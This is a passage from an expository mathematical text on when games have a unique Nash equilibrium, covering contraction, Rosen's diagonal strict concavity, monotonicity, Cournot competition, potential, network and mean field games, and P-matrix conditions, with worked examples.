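Rabbani and colleagues also bound how far a wrong model of player 2 can leave player 1 from equilibrium. Player 1 repeatedly takes a small step in the direction that lowers its cost, while player 2 reacts. In the linear game with d = 1/2 and a step size of 0.48, their formula implies that each step cuts player 1's distance from equilibrium by at least a fifth. If the predicted reaction is off by up to 0.01, player 1 ends up within 0.012 of the true equilibrium choice.

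### Stability and dominance

When the best-response map is a contraction, players who keep responding to what the others did last time converge to the unique equilibrium from any starting point. Players can also find it by reasoning, because the game is *dominance solvable*, which means that repeatedly deleting choices that do worse than some other choice, whatever the rivals do with their remaining choices, leaves a single profile. *Dominance solvability and Cournot stability* (Moulin, 1984) is the classic treatment of the connection between this kind of reasoning and convergence.

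The linear game with d = 1/2 shows the process. A choice above 1 is always worse than 1, so both players can rule it out. The best response to anything between 0 and 1 lies between 1/2 and 1, and since each payoff has a single peak, every choice below 1/2 is worse than 1/2. The next rounds leave the ranges 1/2 to 3/4, then 5/8 to 3/4, then 5/8 to 11/16. Each range is half as wide as the one before, and they close in on 2/3. The players reach 2/3 without needing a correct guess about each other's choices, as long as both avoid dominated choices, both know this, and so on. In general, if the best responses form a contraction with factor k, each round leaves ranges at most k times as wide as those before.

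With d = 2, the first round of deletion leaves the range from 0 to 1 and the next removes nothing, while iterating best responses from (0, 0) alternates between (1, 1) and (0, 0). Deletion also stalls in the copying game, even though its equilibrium is unique. This happens because player 2's choices between 0 and 2 justify player 1's choices between 0 and 6, which justify all of player 2's.

Contraction is a demanding condition because any model without these extra properties must fail every version of the test. *On the Dominance Solvability of Large Cournot Models* (1995) shows how much this can exclude in markets where firms compete in output and both demand and the number of firms are large. Such a market is dominance solvable if and only if the corresponding competitive market is stable under cobweb dynamics, in which producers base the next period's output on the current price. With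 linear supply and demand, this requires supply to be less sensitive to price than demand is.

Contraction isn't necessary even for stability and dominance solvability. Suppose two players each choose a number between 0 and 10, with best response min(10, 1 + 2xⱼ). The slope is 2 below the cap, so a round of best responses can double the distance between two profiles. If both choices were below 10, they would satisfy x₁ = 1 + 2x₂ and x₂ = 1 + 2x₁, which gives −1 for each, outside the allowed range. So at least one player chooses 10, the other's best response is then 10, and (10, 10) is the only equilibrium. Repeated best responses starting from zero go to 1, 3, 7 and then 10, and they reach 10 at least as fast from any other starting point. Iterated deletion of dominated choices removes everything below 1, then below 3, then below 7, then below 10.

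Four rounds of this map send every profile to (10, 10), so together they form a contraction with factor 0. This implies uniqueness, because every equilibrium is a fixed point of B and therefore also of four rounds of B. Czesław Bessaga proved a more general converse in 1959: if a map and all its repetitions have the same single fixed point, the map is a contraction under some measure of distance. Failing the slope tests in a game like this one may therefore only mean that the modeller has not found the right distance. No such distance exists for the copying game, because its best responses cycle and a contraction cannot cycle.

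### Players with private information

In a *Bayesian game*, each player knows something that the others don't, called the player's type, such as a firm's own costs. A strategy is then a function that assigns an action to every possible type, and an equilibrium is a profile of functions. Su and Xu show that Banach's theorem carries over to this larger space under these conditions:

- Actions and types lie in closed, bounded, convex sets, and payoffs and marginal payoffs meet mild continuity and integrability conditions.
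- The curvature of player i's payoff in player i's own action is at least σᵢ, whatever the types and the rivals' actions.
- A one-unit change in player j's action shifts player i's marginal payoff by at most τᵢⱼ.
- The matrix with entries τᵢⱼ/σᵢ off the diagonal, and zeros on it, has a spectral radius below 1.

The game then has exactly one equilibrium, and the equilibrium action is unique for every type. If each player's beliefs about the others' types change continuously with the player's own type, the equilibrium strategies are continuous.

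The condition is no stricter when players have private information. A player who doesn't know the rivals' types responds to an average over them, and if two strategies differ by at most δ at every type, their averages also differ by at most δ. Earlier existence proofs required all the candidate best-response functions to be continuous to a common degree, which is hard to check, but Su and Xu's proof does not require this. Best-response iteration on the strategies also converges at a known rate.

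In their main application, three firms with private costs choose outputs. Price falls by β per unit of total output, and each firm's marginal cost rises by c per unit of its own output. The slope of a firm's best response to each rival's output is β/(2β + c) in absolute value, so the row sum is 2β/(2β + c), which is below 1 for any positive c. With n firms, the row sum is below 1 only if c > (n − 3)β, so with ten firms marginal cost would have to rise more than seven times as fast as price falls. Uniqueness in such markets does not depend on contraction, however.

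*Risk-Averse Bayesian Games with an Unknown Type Distribution* (2026) extends the condition to risk-averse players who are still learning how types are distributed. Each entry of the matrix also contains constants for how much the players' risk measures amplify changes in losses and marginal losses. The more they amplify these changes, the weaker the interaction between players has to be. Under this condition, there is at most one equilibrium in each round of learning.

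Su and Xu present their condition as a complement to an older one by Ui, which requires the derivative matrix of the marginal payoffs to be negative definite for every combination of types. They give a two-player game in which only theirs holds. The players' payoffs are

u₁ = −θ₁a₁ − a₁²/2 − 2a₁a₂ and u₂ = −θ₂a₂ − a₂²/2 − (2/5)a₁a₂,

where θᵢ is player i's type and aᵢ is player i's action. The absolute slopes are 2 and 2/5, with a product of 0.8, so the map is a contraction. Ui's condition fails because the average of the two cross effects, 1.2, exceeds the curvature of 1.

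The difference disappears, however, if we multiply player 2's payoff by 5, which changes no one's best response. With the sign reversed, the derivative matrix becomes

| | a₁ | a₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Player 2 | 2 | 5 |

This matrix is positive definite, so Ui's condition holds. Suitable multipliers exist whenever the spectral radius in Su and Xu's condition is below 1, by a standard result on matrices whose off-diagonal entries are all zero or negative. Any game that Su and Xu's test shows to have a unique equilibrium therefore also satisfies Ui's condition after rescaling, but their test also shows that best-response iteration converges.

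## Marginal payoffs that push back

Ten firms that compete in output can have exactly one equilibrium even when their best responses are far from a contraction. The proof uses a condition that Rosen introduced in 1965. Whenever the players move from one strategy profile to another, the change in their marginal payoffs must, on balance, push them back towards the first. Ui's condition for games with private information is a version of Rosen's.

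### Rosen's theorem

Suppose each player i chooses xᵢ from a closed, bounded, convex set, and has a smooth payoff that is concave in xᵢ. Give each player a fixed positive weight rᵢ. The game satisfies *diagonal strict concavity* if

Σᵢ rᵢ (Fᵢ(x) − Fᵢ(y))(xᵢ − yᵢ) > 0

for every pair of different profiles x and y. Since Fᵢ is player i's marginal payoff with the sign reversed, player i's term is positive when i's marginal payoff is lower at the profile where i does more. Some terms may be negative, as long as the weighted sum is positive. If the condition holds for some choice of weights, the game has exactly one equilibrium.

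Existence follows from Debreu's theorem. To prove uniqueness, suppose that x and y are both equilibria.

1. At x, player i cannot gain by moving from xᵢ towards yᵢ, so Fᵢ(x)(yᵢ − xᵢ) ≥ 0.
2. At y, player i cannot gain by moving from yᵢ towards xᵢ, so Fᵢ(y)(xᵢ − yᵢ) ≥ 0.
3. Adding the two inequalities gives (Fᵢ(x) − Fᵢ(y))(xᵢ − yᵢ) ≤ 0.
4. Multiplying by rᵢ and adding over all players shows that the weighted sum is at most zero. Diagonal strict concavity makes the sum positive for any two different profiles, so x = y.

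The argument works without a formula for the best responses, and it covers both corner and interior equilibria.

None of the four steps uses the concavity of the payoffs, although the proof of existence does. The condition implies that each player's payoff is concave in their own choice. If x and y differ only in player i's choice, a single term of the sum remains, and its sign means that i's marginal payoff falls as i does more. This concavity covers only one player moving alone, while the condition also covers several players moving together.

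The lecture slides *Teoria dei giochi* give an example in which this omission matters. Two players choose numbers between 0 and 1, with payoffs −x₁² + 2x₁x₂ and −x₂² + 3x₁x₂. Each payoff is strictly concave in the player's own choice, but (0, 0) and (1, 1) are both equilibria. F equals (0, 0) at the first equilibrium and (0, −1) at the second, so the weighted sum for this pair is −r₂, which is negative for any weights. Replacing the coefficients 2 and 3 with 1 makes the condition hold with equal weights and leaves (0, 0) as the only equilibrium.

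Rosen also gave a test that uses derivatives. Suppose Jᵣ is the game matrix J with each row i multiplied by rᵢ. If Jᵣ + Jᵣᵀ is positive definite (all its eigenvalues are positive) at every profile, the game is diagonally strictly concave. This works because the weighted sum for x and y is an average of (x − y)·Jᵣ(x − y) along the straight line from y to x, and the condition makes this quantity positive at every point of the line.

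For two players, suppose J has rows (1, b) and (c, 1) at every profile. The test requires weights r₁ and r₂ with (r₁b + r₂c)² < 4r₁r₂, and such weights exist exactly when bc < 1. If b and c have opposite signs, some weights make r₁b + r₂c zero, so the requirement holds. If they have the same sign, the best choice is r₁b = r₂c, which reduces the requirement to bc < 1. The two-player contraction test also required bc > −1, which this test does not.

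For example, the earlier game in which best responses cycle forever passes this test. Player 1's best response in that game is 3x₂, capped at 10, and player 2's is the larger of 2 − x₁ and zero. The rows of J are (1, −3) and (1, 1), and with weights 1 and 3 the matrix in the test has 2 and 6 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere.

A more gradual adjustment does converge in this game. Rosen proved that if each player continuously moves in the direction that raises their payoff, at a speed proportional to their weight, the players approach the unique equilibrium from any starting point. The squared distance to the equilibrium falls at a rate of at least twice the weighted sum in the condition.

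### Variational inequalities and three degrees of monotonicity

Adding the players' first-order inequalities gives the variational inequality from the first section, F(x)·(y − x) ≥ 0 for every feasible profile y. When payoffs are concave, x is an equilibrium exactly when it satisfies this inequality. Sakos (2025) proves both directions in *Foundations of Variational Inequalities*. Every equilibrium satisfies the inequality even without concave payoffs, so if the inequality has at most one solution, the game has at most one equilibrium. For the converse, let y differ from x only in player i's choice. The inequality then means that the slope of player i's payoff is not positive in any feasible direction from xᵢ, and concavity guarantees that such a point is a maximum. Without concavity, it might be only a local maximum, or even a minimum.

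Multiplying a player's payoff by a positive number does not change their best responses, so the weights can be absorbed into F. F's guarantees then depend on how strongly it pushes back. In the table, x and y are any two different feasible profiles. F is continuous, each player's payoff is concave in their own choice, and the feasible set is closed and convex.

| F is | if (F(x) − F(y))·(x − y) is | Equilibria |
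|---|---|---|
| monotone | at least 0 | a convex set, which may be empty or infinite |
| strictly monotone | above 0 | at most one |
| strongly monotone | at least α‖x − y‖² for a fixed α > 0 | exactly one |

The linear game illustrates the first and last rows. F is monotone at d = 1, where the equilibria form a line segment, and at d = −1, where there is no equilibrium. For d strictly between −1 and 1, F is strongly monotone with α = 1 − |d|. When F is monotone, the set of equilibria is convex because x is an equilibrium exactly when F(y)·(y − x) ≥ 0 for every feasible y. Each of these inequalities is linear in x, so any weighted average of two solutions is also a solution.

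When choices have no upper limit, a game with a strictly monotone F may have no equilibrium, as in the earlier game with best responses √(1 + xⱼ²). Strong monotonicity guarantees existence even then, which is why Parise and Ozdaglar prefer it to Rosen's condition.

Rock-paper-scissors is a monotone game. Sakos shows that in its mixed strategies (F(x) − F(y))·(x − y) is zero for every pair of profiles, because the game is zero-sum. No game in mixed strategies can be strictly monotone, since expected payoffs are linear in a player's own probabilities. Subtracting (μ/2)‖xᵢ‖² from each player's payoff, with μ > 0, makes F strongly monotone with α = μ, but it also changes the game.

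Strong monotonicity also makes Banach's theorem applicable again. Suppose F changes by at most L per unit of distance, and let each player simultaneously take a step of size γ in the direction that raises its own payoff, stopping at the limits of its range. Each step multiplies the squared distance between any two profiles by at most 1 − 2γα + γ²L², which is below 1 when γ is below 2α/L². The map is then a contraction, and its only fixed point is the equilibrium.

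The constant α also limits how far errors in the marginal payoffs can move the equilibrium. If a modeller estimates marginal payoffs by simulation, and the estimate of F is never more than δ from the true F, then any equilibrium of the estimated game lies within δ/α of the true equilibrium. This follows from adding the first-order inequalities of the two games, as in the uniqueness proof.

### Cournot competition with any number of firms

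In Cournot's model, n firms choose how much of the same good to produce. Suppose the price is A − bQ, where Q is total output, and each unit costs firm i an amount cᵢ. Firm i's marginal profit is A − cᵢ − bQ − bqᵢ, so the game matrix is

J = b(I + E),

where I is the identity matrix and E is the matrix of ones. For any vector of changes z,

z·Jz = b(Σᵢ zᵢ² + (Σᵢ zᵢ)²),

which is at least b‖z‖². F is therefore strongly monotone with α = b however many firms there are, and the equilibrium is always unique, even if some firms have such high costs that they produce nothing.

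Under best-response iteration, by contrast, each firm cuts its output by half a unit for every extra unit that a rival produces. If every firm is one unit above its equilibrium output, each firm's next choice is (n − 1)/2 units below it. The deviation therefore halves each round with two firms, stays the same size with three and grows by half with four. Theocharis pointed this out in 1960, and *The Cournot–Theocharis problem reconsidered* (Cánovas, Puu and Ruíz, 2008) notes that Tord Palander had made the argument in 1939.

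Sakos works out a market with two firms in which the price is 14 − Q and each unit costs 2. The table adds a third and a fourth firm and starts every firm at an output of 2.

| Firms | Equilibrium output per firm | Output per firm in successive rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 5, 3.5, 4.25, 3.88, … |
| 3 | 3 | 4, 2, 4, 2, … |
| 4 | 2.4 | 3, 1.5, 3.75, 0.38, 5.44, 0, 6, 0, 6, … |

In the run with four firms, the swings grow until they reach the floor at zero, and then all four firms alternate between producing nothing and 6 units. The market still has exactly one equilibrium, though a modeller who saw this output might suspect none or several. Firms that adjust more slowly reach it. If each firm moves only a fraction s of the way to its best response, the process converges whenever s is below 4/(n + 1). With four firms and s = 1/2, each firm's output goes from 2 to 2.5, then 2.375, then 2.406.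 *Theocharis Problem Reconsidered in Differentiated Oligopoly* (Matsumoto and Szidarovszky, 2014) reports that continuous adjustment is stable for any number of firms.

Now suppose the products are not identical, so that each unit of a firm's own output lowers its price by 1 and each unit of a rival's output lowers it by g. When g is positive, the products are substitutes. J is then (2 − g)I + gE, which is positive definite for every n if g is at most 1, but best-response iteration converges only if n < 1 + 2/g. When g is negative, the products are complements, and an extra unit from one firm raises the others' prices. The smallest eigenvalue of J is then 2 − (n − 1)|g|, which is positive when n < 1 + 2/|g|. Best-response iteration converges under the same condition. The gap between the conditions for uniqueness and convergence therefore appears here only with substitutes, where more output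 from one firm discourages the others from producing.

The same calculation applies to the earlier market with private costs, where price fell by β and marginal cost rose by c per unit of output. The game matrix is (β + c)I + βE, which is positive definite for any number of firms n, so Ui's condition guarantees a unique equilibrium.

### Potential games

The game matrix is symmetric in the linear Cournot model, which makes the model a *potential game*, a class that Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley defined in 1996. A function P is a potential if its derivative with respect to each player's choice equals that player's marginal payoff. F is then the gradient of −P, and J is the matrix of second derivatives of −P. For smooth payoffs on a convex set of profiles, a potential exists exactly when J is symmetric at every profile. For the Cournot firms,

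P(q) = Σᵢ (A − cᵢ)qᵢ − (b/2)(Σᵢ qᵢ² + Q²).

P is generally not the firms' total profit. It only has to match each firm's incentives when that firm moves alone.

When the payoffs are concave in each player's own choice, the equilibria are the profiles that meet the first-order conditions for maximising P over the feasible set. If P is strictly concave, only its maximiser meets these conditions, so the equilibrium is unique. The uniqueness theorem gives the same result, because P is strictly concave exactly when F is strictly monotone. Parise and Ozdaglar note the same equivalence between strong concavity and strong monotonicity.

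For the linear game with a = 1, the potential is

P(x) = x₁ + x₂ − x₁²/2 − x₂²/2 − d x₁x₂.

With d = 1/2, the graph of P is a dome with one peak. With d = 1, it has a level ridge along x₁ + x₂ = 1, and every point on the ridge is an equilibrium. With d = 2, it has two peaks of height 1/2, at (1, 0) and (0, 1), and a saddle of height 1/3 at (1/3, 1/3). The saddle is an equilibrium because each player controls only one coordinate, and changing either coordinate alone lowers P. The players could raise P only by both moving at once, one up and the other down.

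Weights can turn some other games into potential games by making J symmetric, as the factor of 5 did in Su and Xu's example. Weights cannot do this when two players affect each other with opposite signs, so the potential method does not cover the game that cycled between 0 and 6. Rosen's theorem covers that game because it does not require J to be symmetric.

Abraham Neyman proved in 1997 that a game with a smooth, strictly concave potential and closed, bounded, convex choice sets has only one *correlated equilibrium*. In a correlated equilibrium, a mediator draws a profile at random from a known distribution and privately tells each player their part, and no player gains by departing from it. Every Nash equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium, including those in which players randomise independently, so Neyman's result is stronger than uniqueness of the Nash equilibrium. Ui showed in 2008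 that Rosen's condition is enough to guarantee a unique correlated equilibrium.

The proof is nearly the same as before. Let x* be the Nash equilibrium and let X be the random profile that the mediator draws. A player who hears Xᵢ cannot gain on average by moving towards xᵢ*, and at x* no player can gain by moving towards Xᵢ. Weighting these inequalities by rᵢ, adding them and averaging over the draws shows that the average of Σᵢ rᵢ(Fᵢ(X) − Fᵢ(x*))(Xᵢ − xᵢ*) is at most zero. The sum is positive whenever X differs from x*, so the mediator must always recommend x*. Players in such a game therefore cannot sustain any other outcome by talking beforehand or watching a common signal.

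### Network games

In many models each player responds to only some of the others. Parise and Ozdaglar study games in which player i's payoff depends on the other players' choices only through the weighted sum Σⱼ Gᵢⱼxⱼ, where Gᵢⱼ ≥ 0 measures how strongly player j influences player i. Let κ₁ be the smallest curvature of any player's payoff in that player's own choice, and let κ₂ be the largest shift in marginal payoff per unit of the weighted sum. Their conditions for uniqueness all have the form κ₁ > κ₂w, where w is one of three measures of the network.

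| Measure w | Meaning | Guarantee | Simultaneous best responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| spectral norm of G | the largest factor by which G can lengthen a vector | F is strongly monotone, so the equilibrium is unique | converge |
| infinity norm of G | the largest total influence on any one player | the equilibrium is unique, but F need not be monotone | converge |
| absolute value of the smallest eigenvalue of G | for symmetric networks only | the equilibrium is unique under extra assumptions | may not converge |

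On a symmetric network the third measure is never larger than the first, and the first is never larger than the second, so the eigenvalue condition is the easiest to meet. But it guarantees nothing unless the players discourage each other. Suppose each player chooses one number and reacts to neighbours with the same strength κ. If players discourage each other, J is I + κG, and its smallest eigenvalue depends on the smallest eigenvalue of G. If they encourage each other, J is I − κG, and its smallest eigenvalue depends on the largest eigenvalue of G, which equals the spectral norm. When the strengths differ between players, F may not be monotone even if all effects are discouraging. Parise and Ozdaglar prove uniqueness even then, provided each player chooses a single number, using a weaker property related to P-matrices, whose principal minors are all positive.

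The Cournot market is a network in which every firm is linked to every other firm. Its spectral norm is n − 1 and its smallest eigenvalue is −1. Since κ₁ = 2b and κ₂ = b, the eigenvalue condition holds for every n, while the other two hold only for n = 2.

The pattern of links can matter more than their number. In the earlier example of six players in two groups of three, with links only between the groups, all three measures equal 3, so the boundary is d = 1/3. If the players also link up within their own groups, each has five neighbours instead of three, but the smallest eigenvalue rises from −3 to −1 and the equilibrium is unique for every d below 1. The extra links make it harder for one group to be active while the other is idle, because members of the active group now discourage each other too.

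The infinity norm is useful for networks in which influence runs mostly one way. Parise and Ozdaglar give an example with a trend-setter who influences everyone else more than anyone influences the trend-setter. The network's spectral norm is 1.74 and its infinity norm is 1.2. If the players encourage each other and κ₁ = 1, the spectral norm condition proves uniqueness for κ₂ up to 0.57, and the infinity norm condition proves it for κ₂ up to 0.83.

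*Equilibrium and Pricing in Consumer Networks with Nonlinear Utilities* finds that neither the contraction test nor the unweighted monotonicity test implies the other. In one two-person example, person 1 responds to person 2 with slope s and person 2 ignores person 1. The contraction test succeeds for every s, but the monotonicity test succeeds only for s below 2. With weights, the monotonicity test succeeds for any s if person 2's weight is more than s²/4 times person 1's. In the other example, person 1 responds to person 2 with slope s and person 2 responds to person 1 with slope −s. Here the monotonicity test succeeds for every s, while the contraction test succeeds only for s below 1. Weights can't remove that limit, because they don't change the product of the two slopes, which has absolute value s².

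### A continuum of players

*Mean field games* model very large populations in which no single player noticeably affects the whole. Each player responds to the distribution m of what everyone else is doing. Jean-Michel Lasry and Pierre-Louis Lions, who helped found the subject in 2006 and 2007, showed that the same inequality, stated for a continuum of players, guarantees uniqueness.

In the simplest version, each person picks a place x and receives a reward f(x, m) that depends on how the population is spread out. In equilibrium everyone is at a place that is best given m, so the average of f(x, m) over m is at least its average over any other distribution m′. Suppose that m and m′ are both equilibria. Adding the two inequalities gives

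∫ (f(x, m) − f(x, m′)) (m − m′)(dx) ≥ 0.

The strict Lasry–Lions condition requires this integral to be negative for every pair of different distributions, so m and m′ must be equal. The function −f corresponds to F.

Suppose two beaches have rewards 1 − m₁ and 1/2 − m₂, where m₁ and m₂ are the shares of the population on each. The integral is −(m₁ − m₁′)² − (m₂ − m₂′)², so the condition holds. In the only equilibrium, three quarters of the people are on the first beach and everyone receives 1/4. If people instead like company and the rewards are 1 + m₁ and 1/2 + m₂, the condition fails and there are three equilibria, with all, none or a quarter of the people on the first beach.

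In the full theory, players steer their positions over time at a cost. If this cost is strictly convex and does not depend on the crowd, it is enough for uniqueness that the integral is zero or negative for both the rewards along the way and the final reward.

Wang and Xia (2026), in *Kernel-Based Heterogeneous Mean Field Games on a Continuum Type Space*, extend this kind of argument to populations with a continuum of types. Each agent controls a randomly disturbed state and responds to a weighted average of the mean states of all types. Their existence proof uses a map from an assumed population path to the path that results when everyone responds to it. This map multiplies distances by at most Cκ, where κ measures the strength of the interaction and C is a constant of the model, so a contraction proof would need Cκ < 1. For uniqueness they instead assume an inequality, summed over all types,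 that can hold when Cκ is above 1. The inequality compares two complete profiles of states and shadow prices, each combined with the population averages it generates. They also derive a simpler sufficient test that compares the curvature in each agent's own problem with κ.

### What the condition demands

The inequality must hold for every pair of profiles, including profiles that no player would choose, but in some models a single calculation covers them all. Sonin, Gaitsgori and Malinovsky (2026), in *The Game of Marginal Utilities*, study players who each divide a fixed budget among several projects. A player who puts x into project i receives aᵢx/(bᵢ + Tᵢ), where Tᵢ is the players' total investment in the project and bᵢ > 0 is outside investment. They prove that F is strongly monotone on the whole set of profiles, with equal weights and α equal to the smallest value of aᵢbᵢ/(bᵢ + R)³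 over the projects, where R is the sum of all budgets. The equilibrium is therefore unique. They also use α to choose a step size at which small simultaneous adjustments converge, although best responses in the same game can cycle.

This α shrinks to zero as outside investment disappears, and at zero the model becomes a contest in which players receive shares proportional to what they put in. In *Generalising Diagonal Strict Concavity Property for Uniqueness of Nash Equilibrium*, Altman, Hanawal and Sundaresan (2016) examine such a contest with two bidders. Bidder i pays bᵢ for a share bᵢ/(b₁ + b₂) of a prize worth 1. The only equilibrium is (1/4, 1/4), yet they show that the derivative test fails for every choice of weights. It fails where bidder 2 bids zero, because bidder 1 then has the whole prize and bidder 1's marginal payoff no longer changes with their own bid.

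The failure occurs only at the edge of the set, however. With equal weights, the two cross effects cancel whenever both bids are positive, and the diagonal entries of the test matrix, 4b₂/(b₁ + b₂)³ and 4b₁/(b₁ + b₂)³, are positive. No equilibrium includes a zero bid, because any positive bid wins everything against zero, and a smaller positive bid would always be better. Applying Rosen's proof to positive bids alone therefore shows that the equilibrium is unique.

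Altman and colleagues prove uniqueness for any number of bidders whose values Uᵢ are increasing and concave in the share. They compare bidder i's bid in one equilibrium with the bid that would give i its share from the other equilibrium if the total of the bids stayed the same, rather than with i's actual bid in the other equilibrium. Adding the resulting inequalities cancels the costs of the bids, because shares always sum to 1. The remaining terms depend only on Uᵢ′(s)(1 − s), which falls as the share s rises, so the shares in the two equilibria must be equal. The shares determine the total, so the bids must be equal too.

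The same weights also have to work at every profile. Suppose the rows of J are (1, −3) and (−0.1, 1) at one profile, and (1, −0.1) and (−3, 1) at another. Each matrix passes the test with suitable weights, but the first requires player 1's weight to be less than 0.38 times player 2's, and the second requires it to be more than 2.6 times player 2's, so no weights work at both profiles. No general recipe exists for finding weights when J varies, and a failed search for them doesn't show that a second equilibrium exists. For example, in the earlier game with best responses min(10, 1 + 2xⱼ), no weights work at any profile, but (10, 10) is the only equilibrium.

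When players share a constraint, the equilibrium may not be unique. Altman and colleagues describe players who claim portions of a pie of size 1 and care only about their own portion. Every division of the whole pie is an equilibrium, as with the firms that shared a capacity. The uniqueness proof fails at its first step. If x = (1, 0) and y = (0, 1), player 2 cannot move from 0 to 1 while player 1 keeps the whole pie, so the proof cannot use player 2's first-order inequality.

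Rosen's theorem still shows that each choice of weights gives exactly one normalised equilibrium (one where the players' weighted shadow prices are equal). Suppose two players each value a portion z at ln(1 + z). With equal weights the normalised equilibrium is (0.5, 0.5), and if player 1's weight is one and a half times player 2's, it is (0.8, 0.2). Because the weights select the equilibrium when constraints are shared, a modeller who reports a unique normalised equilibrium also has to justify the weights. When each player has separate constraints, the weights are used only in the proof and do not affect the equilibrium.

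## Sign conditions on the game matrix

Rosen's uniqueness proof shows that if x and y were two different equilibria, the product (Fᵢ(x) − Fᵢ(y))(xᵢ − yᵢ) would be zero or negative for every player i. Rosen's condition rules this out by requiring a weighted sum of these products to be positive for any two different profiles, but it is enough for at least one player's product to be positive.

A map F with this property is a *P-function*. *Real and Complex Monotone Communication Games* (Scutari, Facchinei and colleagues, 2012) states that a game whose F is a P-function has at most one equilibrium. If the largest of the products is always at least a fixed positive multiple of ‖x − y‖², the game has exactly one, even when choices have no upper limit.

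### P-matrices and the Gale–Nikaido theorem

A *principal minor* of a square matrix is the determinant of the submatrix left after deleting some rows, or none, and the columns with the same numbers. A *P-matrix* is a square matrix whose principal minors are all positive. For the two-player linear game, the principal minors of J are 1, 1 and 1 − d², so J is a P-matrix exactly when d lies between −1 and 1.

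P-matrices have an equivalent description in terms of signs. J is a P-matrix exactly when, for every non-zero change z in the profile, some player has zᵢ(Jz)ᵢ > 0. Since F(x) − F(y) = J(x − y) in a linear game, this is the P-function property. The equivalence takes one argument in each direction:

- Suppose J is a P-matrix but zᵢ(Jz)ᵢ ≤ 0 for every player. For each player with zᵢ ≠ 0, write (Jz)ᵢ = −eᵢzᵢ with eᵢ ≥ 0. Restrict J to these players and add the numbers eᵢ to its diagonal. The resulting matrix sends z to zero, so its determinant is zero. But that determinant expands into principal minors of J multiplied by products of the eᵢ, and one term is a principal minor on its own, so it is positive.
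- Suppose J passes the sign test. Then so does every smaller matrix left after striking out players, since we can set their changes to zero. Such a matrix cannot have a real eigenvalue that is zero or negative, because its eigenvector would fail the test. Complex eigenvalues come in pairs with a positive product, so every principal minor is positive.

The sign test also shows how the P condition relaxes Rosen's. Rosen's condition requires a single set of weights rᵢ that makes Σᵢ rᵢzᵢ(Jz)ᵢ positive for every nonzero z, whereas the P condition lets the weights depend on z, so the positive term can come from a different player for each z.

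For nonlinear games, David Gale and Hukukane Nikaido proved in 1965 that if J is a P-matrix at every point of a rectangular region, F is one-to-one there. Their proof cannot use the method behind Rosen's derivative test, which averages J along the line between two profiles, because an average of P-matrices need not be a P-matrix. For example, the two matrices in the previous section for which no common weights worked, with rows (1, −3), (−0.1, 1) and (1, −0.1), (−3, 1), are both P-matrices with determinant 0.7, but their average has determinant about −1.4.

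Gale and Nikaido instead showed that if y is at least as large as x in every coordinate and F(y) is no larger than F(x) in any coordinate, then y = x. Reversing the direction in which we measure some players' choices doesn't change any principal minor, so for any two profiles x and y we can make y at least as large as x in every coordinate. Players who make the same choice in both profiles drop out of the comparison, and the condition on smaller groups of players covers the rest.

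This argument shows that F is a P-function as well as one-to-one, which matters when equilibria can lie at the limits of players' ranges. In the linear game with d = 2, J has determinant −3, so F is one-to-one, but the game has three equilibria, at which F equals (0, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 0). Being one-to-one rules out a second profile at which F is zero, but not equilibria at the limits where F is nonzero.

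The P condition also requires the strategy set to be a rectangle, meaning that each player picks one number from a fixed range, or several numbers that each have their own range. Strong monotonicity works on any closed convex set. When each player chooses several numbers under a joint limit, such as a budget, Parise and Ozdaglar use an intermediate condition that treats each player's numbers as a block.

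If choices have no upper limit, a game can have no equilibrium even though J is a P-matrix everywhere. In the game with best responses √(1 + xⱼ²), for example, J is a P-matrix because the product of the best-response slopes is always below 1. Parise and Ozdaglar guarantee existence with a stricter condition. The sign test must hold by a fixed margin, and it must also hold for matrices that take each row of J from a different profile.

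### Finding the weights profile by profile

Modellers rarely compute the minors one by one, because a game with twenty players has more than a million of them. A common shortcut is to multiply each row of J by a positive number, chosen so that the resulting matrix is positive definite. Every positive definite matrix is a P-matrix, and multiplying rows by positive numbers does not change the signs of the minors, so J is then a P-matrix too. The multipliers may differ from profile to profile.

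Parise and Ozdaglar use this shortcut for network games in which players discourage their neighbours with different strengths. If every link has the same weight in both directions, dividing each player's row by that player's strength makes the matrix symmetric, and the condition on the network's smallest eigenvalue then makes it positive definite. In a nonlinear game, the strengths and therefore the multipliers vary with the strategy profile, so Rosen's theorem may not apply because it uses fixed weights.

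*Inference from Auction Prices* (Hartline, Johnsen and colleagues, 2020) applies the same device to auctions. An analyst sees the price each bidder would pay on winning and wants to recover how much each bidder values the item. The auction awards the item at random, and each bidder's chance of winning is proportional to a weight that rises with their value. The paper constructs an artificial game in which player i's marginal payoff is the observed price minus the price the chosen weights would produce. The bidders' true weights are an equilibrium of this game, so if the equilibrium is unique, the prices determine the values.

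Hartline and colleagues factor the derivative matrix of the prices into a positive diagonal matrix and a matrix with ones everywhere off the diagonal, and prove that the second factor is positive definite. The product is therefore a P-matrix, except at the lowest possible values, where whole rows are zero. They extend the Gale–Nikaido theorem to cover that case.

Uniqueness fails when bidders can win only in groups. In one example, two groups of four compete with a single bidder who values the item at 4. Each member of one group has a value of about 0.375, and each member of the other has a value of about 2.125, yet all eight face the same price. Swapping the two groups' values leaves every price unchanged, so no method can determine from prices which group has the higher values.

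### An exact condition for linear games

In a linear game with choices bounded below by zero, let F(x) = Jx − a, where J has a positive diagonal and a lists the constant terms. The game has exactly one equilibrium for every a if and only if J is a P-matrix.

If J is a P-matrix, the game passes the sign test and so has at most one equilibrium. Because J is the same everywhere, the test also holds with a fixed margin, so an equilibrium exists even if the players' choices are unbounded.

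Conversely, suppose J is not a P-matrix. Then some non-zero z has zᵢ(Jz)ᵢ ≤ 0 for every player i, and we can use z to build a game with two equilibria.

1. Let x contain the positive entries of z, with zeros elsewhere, and let y contain the sizes of the negative entries, so that x − y = z.
2. Choose a so that F(x) contains the positive entries of Jz, with zeros elsewhere. Since F(x) − F(y) = Jz, F(y) then contains the sizes of the negative entries.
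3. Wherever xᵢ > 0, zᵢ is positive, so (Jz)ᵢ is at most zero and Fᵢ(x) = 0. Wherever yᵢ > 0, zᵢ is negative, so (Jz)ᵢ is at least zero and Fᵢ(y) = 0.
4. F is never negative at x or y, so both are equilibria.

In the linear game with d = 2, z = (1, −1) gives Jz = (−1, 1). The construction then gives a = (1, 1), for which (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both equilibria.

The result concerns the whole family of games with a given J, and a particular game can have a unique equilibrium even if J fails the P condition. For example, if d is still 2 but the returns are 1 and 3, the only equilibrium is (0, 3). Failing the P condition therefore shows that some returns produce several equilibria, but not that the returns in the model do.

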